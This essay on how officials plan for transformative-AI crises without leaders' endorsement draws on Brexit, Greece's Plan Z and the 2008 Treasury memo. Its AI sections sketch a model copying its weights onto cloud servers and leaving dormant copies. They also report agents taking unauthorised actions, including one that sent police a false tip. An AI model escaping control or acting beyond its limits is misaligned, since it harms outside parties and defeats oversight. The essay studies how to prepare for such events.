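# Contingency planning for transformative AI without prior endorsement by leaders

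## What a contingency plan is and what it means to endorse one

Contingency planning means deciding, before a crisis, who will do what if a particular event occurs. Armies prepare for invasions this way, and finance ministries for bank failures. Most plans have a sponsor, a leader who asked for the work and expects to read it. But officials also write plans that no leader has requested, occasionally after a leader has refused to discuss the subject. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a natural subject for unrequested plans. Experts disagree about whether it will cause severe crises, so a busy leader has little reason to commit to anything.

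A crisis may leave leaders a few days to decide, but a usable plan usually takes months, because lawyers have to find the powers and agencies have to agree which of them leads. The drafting therefore has to start early, when leaders are often least willing to commit themselves. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, take their examples from American foreign policy. The September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset a president's strategy. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but they mostly had not planned for the hardest versions and had to scramble. *You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people in a crisis have no time to think and fall back on what they studied or wrote earlier, so every AI organisation should keep a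 list of specific tasks ready. The post rests on its author's own reading of history, which includes the warning that after September 11 American officials returned to old reports on intelligence reform and also to an old enemy, Iraq.

### The parts of a plan

A contingency plan is a prepared set of actions, with named actors and legal powers, for use if a stated event occurs. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes one such event, in which an unreleased model copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud servers. The paper asks who would detect this if it happened today, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. A plan consists mostly of written answers to those questions.

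The trigger is the observable event or threshold at which officials mean to use the plan. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the US government to consider fixing triggers in advance for specific AI risks. For the escaped model, the trigger could be the developer's confirmation that a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is running on a machine it does not control. "The model has become dangerous" would not work as a trigger, because officials could reasonably disagree about whether it was true. A threshold can also be too high. At level 5 of the warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, corrective measures no longer work and few ways of containing the system remain, so a plan triggered at that level would start too late to do much good.

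Each action in a plan needs someone to carry it out. In the example, a named cyber agency telephones a named contact at the cloud company, orders the company to suspend the account and sends engineers to preserve the disks. The agency also needs a law that lets it give the order, or at least a draft of one. The bank-rescue memo that US Treasury staff wrote in 2008, for instance, depended on powers that Congress had not yet granted. The agency also needs money, staff on call and people who can recognise the model when they find it. General emergency law can provide much of this. China has had a single framework for emergencies since the early 2000s. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how the framework defines responsibilities and lets officials mobilise resources quickly. Someone drafting an AI plan there would mainly have to add the trigger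 and the actions specific to AI.

Drafters most easily forget the end condition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which stops an AI system from operating freely, from eliminating the threat, which comes later. A contained system might have left dormant copies on scattered devices. If officials switch the servers back on before dealing with those copies, they may have to contain the system again. So the plan needs a test for standing down, perhaps that no copy has been found for thirty days, and an official entitled to declare that the test is met. Legislatures have good reason to distrust emergency powers that have no end condition.

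### Forecasts, scenarios, strategies and other neighbours

Several other kinds of document get called plans, and a government can own a shelf of them without being able to act.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines forecasting as predicting future events or trends from past and present data. A forecast of the cloud escape would give its probability, such as one in twenty before 2029 (an invented figure), but a minister could believe that forecast completely and still not know whom to call.

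A scenario is a story of how the escape might unfold. Wasil and colleagues call their own scenarios "merely illustrative" and do not expect reality to follow them. RAND, the American research institute, builds exercises on such stories. In those that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential*, participants work through an invented AI crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor. Playing out the cloud escape in this way may well reveal that nobody has a plan for it. Writers do not always distinguish scenarios from contingency plans. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls for "scenario plans" for events such as the theft of model weights, but these would be contingency plans, since they are meant to be as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the general plan for nuclear war that the United States kept from 1961 to 2003.

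A strategy is broader than a contingency plan and is always in effect. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and keeping its leaders' options open. A government that followed this advice might spend heavily on making its networks resilient, so that an escaped model could do less damage. It would still have to decide who acts if a model did escape. In American military doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* treats contingency plans as branches and sequels of the campaign plans that commanders are already carrying out.

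A policy proposal is a request for a change now, whether or not anything goes wrong. For instance, the think tank IFP wants US defence and intelligence bodies to agree on security guidelines for protecting model weights from theft and to test them in a government facility. Guidelines like these might make the cloud escape less likely, but they would not help much once it had happened.

A standing capability, finally, is something a government is able to do to a given target. Mengesha and colleagues write each one as a function paired with a target, such as containing a deployed model. Whether a state has a capability, such as being able to make a cloud company cut off a customer within the hour, doesn't depend on there being a crisis. The contingency plan is the document in which officials set out what triggers the use of these capabilities and who is responsible. For example, if a developer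 confirms that a copy of its model exists outside the company, the plan might have a named agency give a specific order under a specific law, and a named official decide when the order ends. Officials can carry out the plan only if the government has the capabilities it relies on.

### Endorsement

Endorsement is a commitment, made before the event by those with authority to act, to use a plan or seriously consider it. An unendorsed plan is one that officials have drafted without that commitment. Leaders' relationship to the drafting can vary considerably, however, so it helps to describe it on a scale.

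| Position | What leaders have done | The plan for an escaped model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Told officials to write it | The head of government wants a draft from the cyber agency by March |
| Permitted | Agreed when officials asked | The agency's chief proposes the work and gets a yes |
| Tolerated | Learned of it and let it continue | The head of government hears of the draft and changes the subject |
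| Unknown | Nothing, since nobody told them | Two analysts keep a draft in a drawer |
| Refused | Declined to commit to the plan or to discuss it | The chief presents the draft and gets a no, but keeps the file |
| Forbidden | Told officials to stop | Any further drafting is disobedience |

The scale measures how much authority the drafters have, not how much the leader dislikes the plan, since a leader who has never heard of a draft might have welcomed it. The largest step is the last, from refused to forbidden, because staff can still legitimately work on a plan after a leader refuses it, but not after the leader forbids it. "Tolerated" and "unknown" will often be the hardest to distinguish afterwards, because a leader may have reasons to claim either.

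An endorsement also comes from a particular level of authority. A minister may commission a plan that the head of government has never seen and the legislature would reject. These levels are unusually visible in American defence planning. The Department of Defense's *Plan Review and Approval Process* (2020) describes how the department reviews and approves contingency plans. According to The Lightning Press' *Joint Operation Planning*, a digest of military doctrine, plans required by the department's central guidance generally go to the defence secretary for review, while a plan that a senior commander orders independently may go no higher than that commander. Congress also sets rules for defence planning, as it did in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. *Defense Reorganization* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined whether the department's guidance on contingency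 plans complied with that act.

A plan needs endorsement from whoever has the authority to order the actions in it, which may mean endorsement at several levels. Gruetzemacher sorts responses to a runaway AI system into three classes of severity. The mildest class includes automated kill switches and the isolation of single systems, which a company could approve by itself. The middle class includes shutting down networks and denying computing power. The most severe includes shutting down power supplies and other critical infrastructure, which presumably only a head of government could order. The head of a cyber agency could have the authority to endorse the milder measures in such a plan but not the rest. Leading AI developers have adopted "if-then commitments", in which a company promises certain safety measures if its models reach a stated level of dangerous capability. These have the form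 of a contingency plan, and similarly, the company has endorsed them but governments may not have. Mengesha and colleagues point out that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed a developer's threshold.

Leaders can endorse the drafting of a plan without endorsing its use. For example, the Department of War's *Guidance for Continuation of Operations During a Lapse in Appropriations* (2025), which covers periods when Congress has not funded the department, carries the heading "For Planning Purposes Only - Do Not Implement" until the deputy secretary or his designee directs otherwise. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, recommends a similar separation for international AI crisis frameworks, in which states could begin drafting now and leave enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty to a later phase of approval. This seems a sensible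 way to start, although it postpones the questions on which such a framework is most likely to fail.

The separation does not hold for measures that have to work automatically. Participants in a US government workshop warned that failures of AI agents may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For accidental failures, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers, cut-offs that act without waiting for a decision, like those stock exchanges use for sudden falls. Someone with authority must agree to the use of a circuit-breaker before anyone can install it, so planners cannot draft one quietly and leave that decision for later. Gruetzemacher thinks that governments could deploy circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty. That is plausible for a switch inside one laboratory, but much less so for a device that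 could halt a commercial data centre on its own.

Adoption is the use of all or part of a drafted plan in an actual decision. Endorsement comes before the event and adoption comes after it, and either can occur without the other. Leaders may drop a plan they had promised to use, or use one they had refused to read. Because using a single legal clause can count as adoption, it is easy to overstate how much of a plan was adopted. A decision that resembles an earlier draft counts as adoption only if the decision-makers or their advisers had the draft or its contents to work from.

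### Transformative AI and loss of control

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy, security or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term refers to AI's effects, whereas AGI refers to what a system can do. AGI might arrive some time before society changed much, or AI might transform society without reaching that level. Mengesha and colleagues consider four kinds of crisis that could occur along the way: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, concentration of power, and loss of control.

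Loss of control here means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and control is hard to regain. This is close to the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the literature and found no agreed definition, which matters to anyone who has to write a trigger. It quotes a broad definition from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which covers a system that deviates from its designers' rules or operates beyond the scope they intended. Read literally, that includes an office assistant that opens the wrong folder, so a government that used it as a trigger could be declaring emergencies every week. The Gladstone Action Plan has a narrow definition,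 in which the system "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". A government that waited for that would declare an emergency too late to do anything about it.

Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harm below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. They admit the boundaries are inexact, but a contingency plan is clearly most useful for bounded loss of control. Gruetzemacher reaches a similar conclusion from the Safety Report's wording, arguing that there is no response to plan where regaining control is impossible, and that the useful work is to make such cases recoverable beforehand. Gradual loss of control is harder to plan for, because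 people who hand over decisions a little at a time may never reach a point when anyone could say the trigger had occurred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts "passively ceding control" as loss of control, whereas the Safety Report concentrates on systems that actively undermine oversight.

The likelihood of any of this is disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of loss of control only weakly plausible, but argues that the uncertainty is large enough to deserve sustained attention. The Safety Report concluded in February 2026 that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

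That judgement came before the events that have made unendorsed planning a pressing question in late 2026. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) took unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The article, whose author works for a security company, puts the true number above 80. About half of the disclosed cases reached an outside party, including the software platform Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal. These cases look like "control incidents", a term US agencies adopted in October for significant uninstructed actions that breach an operator's limits, as the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. An action can qualify even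 if control is easy to regain. But the cases show how a plan's trigger can fail if an incident goes unnoticed. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and by the company's account the tip went undetected for 72 days. Political leaders disagree about whether to restrain AI development at all, so officials who want a plan for the next case may wait a long time for an order to write one.

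## Why leaders withhold endorsement and how officials plan without it

Leaders sometimes have reasons for declining to commit to a contingency plan. The plan helps only if the event happens, but it can harm a leader as soon as journalists learn that it exists. Two European cases show leaders' reasons unusually clearly: the British referendum of June 2016, in which voters chose to leave the European Union (Brexit), and the preparations that European and International Monetary Fund (IMF) officials made in 2012 in case Greece left the euro.

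### What leaders fear from a plan

The most immediate danger is a leak. Philip Hammond was foreign secretary in a government that campaigned for Britain to remain in the EU, and opponents had already called its warnings scaremongering. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Policy Developments July 2016* (2016), a transcript of evidence he gave two weeks after the vote, he argued that if departments' work on the consequences of leaving had become public, people would have seen it as an "unwarranted intervention" in the campaign. Even a competent plan would have carried this risk, because it would have listed the difficulties of leaving, as the Remain campaign was doing.

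Leaders can also be criticized for having no plan. In July 2015, critics attacked the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, and his former finance minister, Yanis Varoufakis, for preparing to leave the euro, having just complained that they had not prepared (Fortune, 2015). But leaders are criticized for lacking a plan only if the crisis comes, whereas a leaked plan can embarrass them whether or not it does. If they think the crisis is unlikely, not planning looks safer for them, even if it is a poor choice for the country.

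Some events become more likely when people learn that officials are planning for them. Bank runs are the standard example. Suppose a Greek saver fears that the government will leave the euro and convert deposits into a weaker currency. Withdrawing the money makes sense when p × d > c, where p is the saver's estimate of the probability of an exit, d is the share of the deposit's value that an exit would destroy, and c is the cost of keeping cash at home, as a share of the deposit. If d is 40 per cent and c is 1 per cent (both invented figures), the saver should withdraw once p passes 2.5 per cent. News that officials are drafting an exit plan, even purely as a precaution, could easily raise p from 1 to 5 per cent. Each withdrawal then weakens the banks, which makes an exit more likely and gives other savers more reason to withdraw.

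Greek savers withdrew more than €3 billion, about 1.5 per cent of the country's economic output, on 15 June 2012, the Friday before a parliamentary election, according to *Inside Europe's Plan Z* (Spiegel, 2014). In 2015, members of the Greek government secretly discussed how to respond to a forced exit from the euro. Strohschneider (2016) finds this secrecy unsurprising, given how savers, businesses and speculators might have reacted.

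However, this reason applies only when the people whose behaviour causes the event can learn of the plan and act on it. Publishing a plan for an earthquake does not make an earthquake more likely. Even where people can react, open planning does not obviously make the event more likely. If officials had planned openly for Brexit, voters might have thought leaving less risky because officials were ready for it, or more risky once they had read what officials expected.

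Planning for an outcome can also look like conceding it. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Implications of Leaving the EU for UK's role in the World* (2016), MPs asked Oliver Letwin, the minister who led the British government's preparations after the EU referendum, why the national security strategy had not mentioned Brexit. He replied that the government had firmly intended to stay in the EU. That is a fair reason to leave Brexit out of a strategy, but not to go without a contingency plan, which exists for the case where the government does not get what it intends. Sir Jeremy Heywood, then the head of the civil service, thought the habit extended beyond one government. In the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons Learned from the EU Referendum* (2016), he described politicians as "very reluctant to put their names to two different scenarios".

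There was a similar taboo about countries leaving the euro. Euromoney's *Breaking up the euro* complained that otherwise rational economists and bureaucrats had to deny any chance of an exit, and recorded the magazine's shock when the German finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, wrote that a country might have to leave as a last resort. The taboo applies only to those who oppose the outcome. The Scottish Government, which wanted independence, published a 670-page White Paper on it before the 2014 referendum, as a Scottish MP reminded Letwin, and nobody took this as an admission of defeat.

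Leaders are short of attention too. Most matters that reach a head of government have a deadline, but a contingency plan has none until its trigger occurs, and putting it off for another week does almost no harm. So leaders can fail to endorse a plan without deciding against it. Officials have the same problem on a smaller scale. Heywood pointed out that in the last weeks of the referendum campaign his staff still had ordinary government business to run, and had also had to prepare to carry out the new membership terms that Prime Minister David Cameron had negotiated with Brussels.

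Finally, the leader who takes the political risk of planning may not be the one who uses the plan. Planning for a Leave vote during his own campaign would have hurt Cameron politically, but he resigned after losing, so Theresa May would have benefited. Officials stay in their jobs when a leader leaves, which may be why they tend to value such plans more than their leaders do.

### What Britain had ready on 24 June 2016

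Hammond told the Foreign Affairs Committee that ministers had discussed contingency planning for a Leave vote before the campaign began and had decided against it, except for measures to deal with immediate pressure on financial markets. Heywood said that Cameron did not want officials talking to the Leave campaign or working out elaborate plans for a Leave vote. Before a general election, by contrast, British officials normally talk to the opposition about its manifesto and start to prepare its legislation. Cameron's instruction was still looser than the one for the Scottish referendum two years earlier, when, by Heywood's account, the civil service did "zero work" on independence.

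The Bank of England and the Treasury had a plan for the markets on the morning after the vote. Letwin told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the plan was comprehensive, carefully co-ordinated between the two institutions and well carried out. Heywood said it had kept markets working and made their reaction much smaller. The markets did keep working, but neither man showed how much worse they would have been without the plan, and both had an interest in praising the part of the preparation that the government had allowed. The Treasury's share of the work is also less clear than Letwin suggested. Hillier (2016), in *Top Treasury Civil Servant admits there was no Brexit plan*, reports that the Treasury's new head told her committee on 7 July that there had been no planning inside the Treasury for a Leave vote. He may have meant planning for anything beyond the first days of market trouble,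 in which case both statements could be true.

Ministers had approved the Bank's market plan. Letwin said that the chancellor and the Bank's governor had made it clear beforehand that they were doing it. On the scale from "ordered" to "forbidden", the plan was at least permitted, so we can't learn from this case whether the Bank's independence would have been enough if ministers had objected.

The rest of the civil service had done some preparation, but less. The government had published papers on how a country leaves under Article 50 of the EU treaty, the alternatives to membership, and the rights and obligations of membership. Heywood told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that Parliament had required this kind of work and that it was extremely valuable after the vote to leave. During the last 28 days of the campaign, when the law restricted what the government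 could publish about the referendum, he and his senior team also held an away-day to discuss what they would face on 24 June. Among other things, they considered the idea of a separate trade department. He did not think Cameron knew about the meeting.

When Letwin took charge after the vote, officials had no team, no detailed body of facts and no papers setting out options, so he set out to produce all three. Britain had few trade negotiators of its own because it had left trade negotiations to the EU for decades. Letwin knew of 43 staff in the business department who worked on trade policy, plus a few elsewhere, but in early July he did not know how many people the new unit would need. Recruitment then went fairly quickly, and by mid-September the government had created two new departments, with about 80 per cent of their senior teams in place.

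The Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's main conclusion, published on 20 July, was that the decision not to tell key departments to plan for a Leave vote "amounted to gross negligence" (quoted in Foster 2016, *Brexit*). The committee held that the decision had worsened uncertainty at home and abroad and made the new government's task much harder. Its chairman, Crispin Blunt, had supported Leave, but other committees reached similar views. The joint committee on the national security strategy thought that the government had put political interests above national security. A later report, quoted in Civil Service World's *PACAC*, found that the government had had "a constitutional and public obligation to prepare for both outcomes".

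Ministers reasonably replied that "Leave" could mean several different relationships with the EU, and that only the prime minister of the day could choose among them. Letwin argued that nobody could have imposed a negotiating strategy on Cameron's successor. Hammond added that much of the uncertainty depended on 27 other governments and that no British plan could have removed it. Heywood, who had less reason than the ministers to defend the ban, also doubted that he could usefully have done much more.

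The reply is sound for the negotiating strategy but not for the rest of the planning. Letwin's unit gathered staff and facts and drafted options that any prime minister could use, without making recommendations or taking a view on when to begin the exit. If officials could do that in July without knowing who the next prime minister would be, they could have done it in May. Besides, nobody planned on a change of leader at the time. Cameron had said that he would stay whatever the result, and Sir Simon McDonald, the Foreign Office's top official, told MPs that his department had expected the government to remain until 2020. That leaves the fear of a leak as the main reason for the ban. Blunt answered that preparations for general elections never leak, though newspapers would have had far more interest in a leak about Brexit.

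The lack of planning continued under Cameron's successor, Theresa May. In March 2017, The Independent reported that the same committee had called her government's failure to prepare for the negotiations ending without a deal "a dereliction of duty".

### Plan Z

European officials planned in secret for a Greek exit from the euro. The prospect of an exit had entered public discussion at the G20 summit in Cannes in November 2011. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, officials began preparing because SYRIZA, a left-wing party opposed to the terms of Greece's bailout, might win the 2012 elections. A Spiegel article, excerpted in RealClearWorld's *Saving the Euro* (2014), says that about two dozen officials did the work in small teams at the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF. They called the result Plan Z. Another passage from the article, quoted in St George West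 (2014), describes the plan as a detailed script for rebuilding Greece's economic and financial infrastructure outside the euro.

The officials insisted they were not trying to push Greece out. They feared an exit would cause bank runs in other weak eurozone economies and lead people to ask which country would be next. But a Greek politician who discovered the script during bailout talks could reasonably have read it as a threat, because creditors who are ready for an exit have less to lose by letting it happen.

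Keeping the teams small helped keep their work secret. The officials also avoided emailing each other, according to a Dutch-language summary by SAP-Rood. In *The Last Bluff*, a book on the Greek crisis, Dendrinou and Varvitsioti report that the EU's 2012 exit plan had the code name "Croatia's Accession to the European Union", so that anyone who came across the title would think of a different country. These precautions seem to have worked, since the plan remained undisclosed until Spiegel wrote about it in May 2014.

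The plan was so secret that even the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, had to ask the Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso, about it. Almost nobody in Greek politics knew of it, although Greek ministers and legislators would presumably have had to carry out much of it. Officials can draft a currency law for another country, but they have to ask someone there to find out whether its parliament would pass it. The ban on email must also have made it harder for specialists outside the teams to check the work, and left less of a record for anyone who inherited it.

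These costs became plainer in 2015, when Greece again came close to default. In June a team of ten EU economists returned to the 2012 plan. Varoufakis and his colleagues had meanwhile been holding secret discussions of their own. Their intention is disputed. Fortune described a plan to take Greece out of the euro, while Strohschneider maintains that almost nobody at the top wanted to leave and that the talks concerned a forced exit. Either way, two groups were preparing for the same event and could not consult each other even on simple matters, such as when the banks would close. Greece and the EU agreed on a third bailout on 13 July, so neither plan was tested. Soon afterwards a recording of Varoufakis describing some of the scenarios became public and drew indignant headlines across Europe.

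It is hard to say whether the secrecy did more good than harm. Savers withdrew €3 billion in a day in June 2012 even though Plan Z was secret, but news of the plan might have made the run much worse. Drafters could perhaps have admitted that they were preparing while keeping the contents secret. By February 2015, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* was reporting that companies, banks and governments across Europe were getting ready for a Greek exit, in an article reposted by Mike Norman Economics (2015). An official admission would still have been risky, because savers would have taken it more seriously than a magazine report.

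### How officials plan anyway

Heywood's away-day illustrates the most informal route, where officials do what nobody has expressly ruled out. He called it background work and denied that it was contingency planning. He said he did not need to clear every hour of his day with the prime minister, and would do work he thought useful "unless we have been told we cannot do it". This route lets officials think, read and meet among themselves, but not consult outsiders or commit money, and it ends as soon as a leader says no. Bernard Jenkin, who chaired the committee that questioned Heywood, wanted officials to have more freedom, saying that ministers' instructions should not constrain the civil service's preparations (Dunton 2016, *Brexit*). That view raises questions of legitimacy as well as prudence.

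A legislature can give officials firmer permission by making the work a legal duty, as New Zealand has done with its long-term insights briefings. Under the *Public Service Amendment Act 2026*, in force since 3 June 2026, the head of the prime minister's department must deliver a briefing at least every three years, "independently of all Ministers". The department must also consult the public on a draft. A prime minister who dislikes the subject therefore cannot lawfully stop the briefing, and officials don't have to explain why they wrote it.

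The new law narrowed the duty by replacing a system of 34 separate briefings with a single one, as RNZ (2026) reported while the bill was before Parliament. Of the 94 submitters on the bill, 68 opposed it, according to the New Zealand Parliament (2025). Most were concerned with its diversity provisions, but some asked how the public service would keep a long-term focus, and the Clerk of the House, David Wilson, raised concerns about the briefings in particular, according to RNZ (2025). A statutory duty therefore protects officials from ministers but not from a parliamentary majority, which ministers often control.

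The duty also doesn't produce a contingency plan. Ministers receive a briefing but don't have to act on it, and because the draft is public, it is a poor place for anything like Plan Z. The independence has limits too, because the same Act makes department heads responsible for carrying out ministers' lawful instructions and requires the Public Service Commissioner to consult the relevant minister when reviewing their performance. Officials will probably keep that in mind when they want to write something unwelcome.

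Another clause of the Act comes closer to requiring contingency plans. Every public service agency must be able to keep its critical functions going during and after any disruption, and must give the commissioner its written plan on request. An agency that pays pensions would have to work out how to keep paying them if its network failed, but not what the government should do about the cause of the failure.

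A legislature can also order work on a particular event. British officials studied the alternatives to EU membership during the ban because Parliament had required it, and Heywood told MPs that if Parliament wants certain work done, "it lies in your hands". A specific order gets officials closer to a usable plan than a general duty to think about the future. But someone in the legislature has to foresee the event and win a vote on it, and the resulting papers are likely to be public.

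Military staffs have standing permission to plan for unlikely wars, while most civilian departments have no similar freedom. Senior American commanders can order some plans on their own authority, without first persuading the president that the event is likely. If such a plan is discovered, it reveals little about what the president intends, because people expect armies to have plans for most things. But a commander cannot promise the help of a civilian agency or a private company, or decide what the country should want from the crisis. For example, an army planning for a Greek exit from the euro could have worked out how to move banknotes safely, but not what the new currency should be worth.

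An independent agency has its own legal mandate, budget and staff. A central bank responsible for financial stability can prepare for a market panic without asking whether ministers like the political event that might cause it. The mandate also limits what the agency can plan. The Bank of England could prepare for markets to fall after the 2016 Brexit referendum, but it was not the Bank's job to recruit trade negotiators or decide what to offer EU citizens living in Britain. If an agency's plan depends on another department's powers, the agency needs that department's agreement, and the department answers to a minister.

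Exercises let people rehearse an event without claiming it will happen. *Der Spiegel*'s article described a bank that spent a working day rehearsing a Greek exit. Staff dealt with worried investors, possible losses on Greek bonds and payments to a country outside the currency zone, and posted instructions for employees on the bank's internal network. A government afraid to rehearse a Greek exit could have used an invented country instead, which would have made a leak less harmful. But an invented country has no real laws, so the exercise could miss the legal problems that make many plans fail. Even if an exercise shows that nobody has the power to close the banks, somebody still has to obtain that power. The answers participants give during an exercise do not commit them or their leaders to anything.

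Outside institutes don't need a leader's permission, which is one reason they have written so much about AI emergencies. They can publish on a subject that ministers refuse to discuss, and a minister can truthfully say that the government was not involved. Parliamentary committees can do something similar. The Foreign Affairs Committee published a report on the implications of the referendum in April 2016, and Blunt claimed that it amounted to more contingency planning than the government had done. But outsiders cannot supply secret information, legal authority or the agreement of the officials named in their plans. They may also misjudge what the eventual leader will want. Late in the referendum campaign, part of the Leave side issued a five-point plan for after a victory. Heywood's senior team read it and made sure they would have answers if a new government asked them to carry it out.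 He told MPs that very little of it had happened by September.

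## How a drafted plan becomes a decision

Some drafts fare much better than the Leave side's five-point plan. In September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the banking system. The request drew on a memo that two Treasury officials had written that spring, when they saw no prospect of Congress approving any of its options. Political scientists and economists have several explanations for why leaders might use a draft like this in a crisis.

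### Four explanations of adoption

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, published by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen in 1972, offers the explanation that gives leaders the least credit. It describes organisations such as universities, whose members disagree about goals, only partly understand how their own methods work, and drift in and out of decisions. Problems, solutions, people and occasions for deciding arrive independently, like rubbish thrown into a bin, and the outcome depends largely on what is in the bin at the time. A solution is somebody's product and often exists before its problem, so its owner carries it around as "an answer actively looking for a question". In the paper's computer simulation, organisations frequently made decisions without solving any problem, either because they decided before anyone had raised one or because the problem had moved to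 another meeting.

If this is right, a leader's earlier refusal should have little effect on whether an unendorsed plan is eventually adopted. It matters much more whether someone who favours the plan is in the room when the leader has to decide something. The plan may also be adopted to address a problem its drafters never considered.

John Kingdon adapted the garbage can model to American federal policy in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after several years of interviewing people who worked on health and transport. He described three streams. In the first, officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or an alarming statistic. In the second, specialists circulate proposals, and those that survive tend to be workable, affordable and agreeable to other specialists. The third is politics, meaning elections, the public mood and pressure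 from organised interests. A policy window opens when advocates have a chance to join all three, and it soon closes. Because a proposal takes longer to work out than a window stays open, Kingdon would expect an unendorsed plan to succeed only if specialists have already argued over it and someone is willing to put time and reputation into promoting it. By that standard, Plan Z would have been unlikely to succeed, because its drafters hid it from almost everyone outside their teams.

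Later reviews give Kingdon's model less support than its popularity suggests. In *A River Runs Through It* (2016), Michael Jones and colleagues examined more than 300 articles that had applied the model between 2000 and 2013. Researchers had used it in many countries and policy areas, mostly for case studies, but they often left out some of its main concepts or defined them inconsistently. Paul Cairney and Michael Jones similarly found in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (2016) that many studies borrowed the vocabulary without doing much to test or develop the theory. A case study of an adopted policy can show the three streams meeting, but it can't show how many well-prepared proposals never had a window, so planners can't use this literature to estimate the probability that leaders will use a given draft.

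Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, is less encouraging for drafters. In its "organisational process" model, governments in a crisis mostly do what their organisations already know how to do. Soviet crews in Cuba, for example, laid out missile sites in the pattern they used at home, which made the sites easier to recognise from the air. Leaders can choose among existing routines, but they can't create a new one in a few days by ordering it. Writing a memo in private gives agencies no practice in carrying out a plan, so on this account an unendorsed plan will probably fail unless it relies on things they have already practised.

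The best-known explanation is only a remark that the economist Milton Friedman made in the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought people like himself should keep alternatives available until political conditions changed. He was thinking of free-market ideas that had been out of favour for decades, so he took it for granted that leaders would not endorse them beforehand. He would therefore expect an unendorsed plan to have a good chance once the crisis came. But many ideas are lying around at any time, and his remark doesn't explain which of them leaders will choose.

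### The Break the Glass memo

Henry Paulson became US Treasury secretary in July 2006 and told his staff to prepare for a financial crisis. Swagel (2009), who was the department's assistant secretary for economic policy, describes the work in *The Financial Crisis*. Officials considered shocks such as terrorist attacks, power blackouts and the failure of a large bank. They outlined a response, assuming that the details would vary.

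The planners mostly looked in the wrong places. In the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History*, a group interview with Paulson and his colleagues, Paulson admits that he briefed President George W. Bush on the risks that summer without mentioning mortgages. The planners also never examined the short-term lending markets where much of the panic later spread. Paulson still thought the exercise was valuable because the agencies had got used to working together.

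The planning became more specific in early 2008. Bear Stearns, an investment bank, collapsed over the weekend of 14 March, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank) provided financing so that JPMorgan could buy it. According to Swagel, the Treasury then concluded that it should start contingency plans in case things got worse. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), written by three people who worked on the rescue at the Treasury, dates the start to February, when Paulson asked his staff to explore options with the Fed, but the secretary wanted the work done whichever date is right.

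So the drafting was close to "ordered" on the scale from "ordered" to "forbidden". Paulson was sympathetic, but he had not committed himself to using the plan. He could not have done so alone, because every option needed money or powers that only Congress could grant, and Congress had not endorsed the plan.

Swagel and Neel Kashkari, another Treasury official, went through more than a dozen versions of the memo in March and April, discussing it within the department and with the Fed in Washington and New York. According to McCormick (2023), in *Break the Glass*, they went with Paulson in April to show it to the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke. They titled it "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan", after a fire alarm behind glass.

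The problem they had in mind was a shortage of bank capital. A bank's capital is roughly the value of what it owns minus what it owes, and it is what absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer. Banks held large amounts of mortgages and of securities built from mortgages, and as these lost value, capital shrank with them. The memo listed four ways for the government to help:

- buy the troubled mortgage assets from the banks
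- leave the assets with the banks but insure them against further losses
- buy stakes in the banks themselves, which adds capital directly
- refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans, so that more borrowers keep paying and the securities recover

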